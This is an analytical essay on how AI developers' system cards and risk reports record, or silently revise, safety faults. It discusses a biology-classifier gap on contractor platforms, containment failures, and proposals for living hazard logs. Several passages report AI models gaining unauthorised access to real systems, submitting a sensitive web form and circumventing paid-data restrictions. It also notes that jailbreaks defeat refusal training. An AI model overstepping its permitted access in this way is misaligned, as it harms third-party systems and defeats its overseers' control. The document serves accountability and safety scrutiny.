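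The fourth correction matters more. Anthropic restated the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. The changelog gives the section numbers but not the original findings, so a reader needs the 7 April file to see what changed.

The changelog for the Fable 5 card is more informative. In the 11 June version, Anthropic (2026) says it changed a safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI systems, and lists the sections it rewrote. It removed a footnote about how the original safeguard affected the model's alignment, because the footnote no longer applied. It kept the welfare section's passages on the original safeguard and labelled them as referring to that version. However, these entries come last, after a note about American spelling, so a hurried reader could mistake the whole list for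 proofreading corrections.

The most reliable way to check a changelog is to save the card on release day and run a text comparison when a new version appears. The comparison should ignore spelling and formatting, or a change like Anthropic's switch to American English will make other differences hard to find. For each remaining difference, the checker can note whether it changed a number, a conclusion, or the system that the card describes, and then look for a changelog entry, since a substantive difference without one is a silent edit.

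Unannounced edits are hard to find without an old copy, though a web page's metadata may show that it changed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) displays the date 9 October, but its metadata records a modification on 10 October. The metadata doesn't show what changed, and the edit could be as small as a repaired link.

A developer can also announce an important edit in a way that is easy to overlook. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made what it called "a minor revision" to a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had explicitly excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under this standard later that month, so its claim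 to meet the standard covered fewer attackers than the same claim would have at the start of May.

Old versions can also stay online. One copy of the February risk report on Anthropic's server has no changelog at the front and still gives the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible", a rating that Anthropic withdrew in August.

### Eleven months without biology classifiers

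Anthropic first deployed its blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, as its main defence against misuse by people with little training. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate the answers.

About 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that the classifiers are meant to stop. It thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

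The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer, so Anthropic received no warning from its own systems.

Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62. This is fairly good evidence that few people made openly dangerous requests, but weaker evidence about a careful attacker, who could have split a project into harmless-looking questions.

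The gap closely matched the danger that most worried Anthropic. In February, Anthropic wrote that an amateur would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Contractors could get that many answers over that long. Without the classifiers, they mainly had to get past the model's training to refuse, and Anthropic wrote in the same report that well-known jailbreaks defeat such training in most models. It also wrote that it would be worse than a public jailbreak if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests, and that it expected such events to be rare.

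In August, Anthropic changed its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Most news coverage, including *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), led instead with the higher rating for misaligned models.

Readers could have seen the new rating for weapons two months earlier, in the June card for Fable 5. Anthropic called the risk "low but still not negligible" there and, for the reasons, referred readers to its latest risk report, which dated from February and said "very low". But Anthropic also used "low" and "very low" interchangeably for the risk from misaligned models in the June card, so even a reader who noticed the missing "very" had little reason to suspect a mistake.

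### False, or silent about its scope?

Anthropic described the coverage of these classifiers several times before it disclosed the gap. Besides the documents already mentioned, its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains who could use the models without the classifiers.

| Document | What Anthropic wrote | How it compares with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation report, May 2025 | Classifiers are "consistent across environments" | Probably meant cloud services; did not mention feedback platforms |
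| Safeguards report, May 2025 | Some users have no classifiers, and "We manually vet these users" | Untrue of the contractors, whom vendors had vetted |
| Risk report, February 2026 | One company has up to 10,000 exemptions and a government product needs no classifiers; other exemptions cover "a few hundred total users" | Left out the contractors, about 50,000 over the whole period |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Regular tests check that the same content is blocked on Amazon's and Google's clouds and Anthropic's own service | Did not list the feedback platforms |
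| Mythos Preview card, April 2026 | Contractors help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" | Did not say whether classifiers ran on this work |
| Fable 5 card, June 2026 | Classifiers "have been deployed with all recent frontier models" | True of the models, but mentioned no exception |

In their ordinary sense, the statements about vetting and the number of exempt users were false. Anthropic could reply that contractors are not "users" and that it never meant to exempt them. The writers may have meant this, but readers wanted to know who could reach the models without classifiers, and the statements left out tens of thousands of those people. The claim of consistency cannot be judged the same way, because Anthropic never defined which environments the claim covered.

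Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the earlier documents, so the errors in them were mistakes rather than lies. The June sentence is harder to excuse, because Anthropic had brought the platforms under the classifiers by then and presumably knew about the gap. It may still have been reviewing the transcripts, but it could have said that a review was under way.

An outsider had almost no chance of discovering the gap. A customer who sent dangerous questions through the ordinary API would have found the classifiers working, and so would participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, who attacked a version with the classifiers on. An outside reviewer of Anthropic's documents would have read an incomplete account of exemptions, because Anthropic's own staff didn't know it was incomplete.

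The contractors who sent dangerous requests during red-teaming had the best chance to notice that no classifier was blocking them, but they would have had to know that one was supposed to. They could also have mistaken the model's own refusal for a block.

The February report lists the services on which Anthropic tested the classifiers, and the cards mention contractors who do adversarial testing. A careful reader who compared the two could still have asked whether the classifiers ran for the contractors and, if so, when Anthropic last tested them there. Answering properly would have required sending a known dangerous prompt through the feedback platforms, which would have exposed the fault. For any safeguard, a checker can ask for a list of every route to the model and the date of the last test on each.

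### What the Hugging Face attack tested

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested what OpenAI had said about keeping experimental models under control. OpenAI never released the research model mainly responsible, so that model had no public card. The GPT-5.6 cards could have described GPT-5.6 accurately without showing readers much about how securely OpenAI tested its other models.

The most relevant earlier statements are the assurances about containment that California's attorney general cites in his lawsuit. If OpenAI gave them without qualification, the attack showed they were wrong. Whether OpenAI should have known they were wrong depends partly on when the other losses of control alleged in the complaint happened.

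After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the research model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. Its card for GPT-6 Astra followed a week later, with the long account of monitoring. OpenAI also reported its new test of whether a model oversteps its limits.

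These additions are useful, but they mostly concern the model's behaviour and whether someone reading its reasoning would notice a problem. A model that never oversteps in one test may still do so elsewhere, and the company's own computers then have to contain it. To judge containment, a checker would need to know whether test environments can reach the internet, who reads the network logs and how quickly someone can stop an agent.

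Anthropic had a similar failure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. According to thezvi, 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access, and Anthropic found the problem only when events at OpenAI led it to search its old records.

In this case the cards had described the models' behaviour correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two tendencies that it says earlier system cards had described: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A reader could have learned from those cards that the models sometimes acted recklessly, but not that a test environment had an open connection to the internet.

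Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, and has asked outside testers of certain unreleased models to follow a set of security practices. In its letter, Casar's office asks whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the logs. The letter repeats a question from 10 August that Anthropic's first reply did not address.

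### Cards with a running record of faults

A card that isn't updated after release omits any fault found later. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that developers would keep up to date. Each safety fault would get an identifier, like the CVE numbers used for known software security flaws. Part of the card would be machine-readable, so that a customer's systems could check whether a fault affects the version in use.

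An entry for Anthropic's classifier gap might contain:

- Safeguard: the blocking classifiers for biological weapons.
- Where it failed: all human-feedback platforms.
- Duration: May 2025 to April 2026.
- People affected: about 50,000, with about 133 million exchanges.
- Cause: a flag for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging.
- Earlier claims affected: the number of exempt users, the vetting of those users, and the February risk rating.
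- Date of publication: 14 August 2026.

The last two items would help outsiders most. Readers of an old card could search the log for its claims, and everyone could see how long the developer took to publish. In this case, publication came about four months after the repair, and Anthropic released the Fable 5 card in between.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, want the identifiers to cover only fixed flaws. This is sensible, because a public list of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but it means a customer can be exposed to a known flaw that isn't yet in the log. An AI flaw may also be harder to declare fixed than a faulty line of code, which programmers can replace. A retrained classifier may stop one jailbreak and still miss a slightly different one.

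A log would also have been empty for the eleven months before Anthropic noticed its gap, so it can't replace tests of the safeguards themselves. If a developer overwrites a living card, readers can no longer see what the developer claimed at release. Developers should keep all dated versions online and publish the log beside them.

Anthropic has begun to do part of this. It says it wants to publish reports on model behaviour more often than its cards and risk reports allow. Its October report describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and models that got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement that the effects were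 minimal.

### Why honest developers can look worse

Anthropic's disclosure of the classifier gap led to a damaging headline in The Next Web. A company that had the same fault but never looked for it, or found it and kept quiet, would have avoided such a headline. Suppose two developers have each made ten serious mistakes, and one publishes eight while the other publishes one. Anyone who counts published mistakes will conclude that the more open developer is eight times worse.

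thezvi takes roughly the right approach. He calls the August report "a moderately positive update overall", because he had expected mistakes about this bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal so many. He adds a condition, which is that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst of it. Nobody outside the company can confirm that, and parts of the report are redacted.

Openness about a mistake should raise a reader's trust in the developer's honesty, but it should not restore trust in the safeguard, because the gap still lasted eleven months and affected 50,000 people. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main worry is that it may have other gaps like this one. The report gives some support for that worry, since Anthropic also found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models.

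A checker can judge a disclosure by how soon it came, whether the developer said which earlier claims it affected, and how much of it outsiders can verify. When Anthropic revised the February rating, it did well at identifying the affected claims but less well on timing. Checkers should also ask developers that have disclosed nothing comparable which routes to the model their classifiers run on, and when someone last tested each one. A dated list in reply would be better evidence than a lack of published faults.
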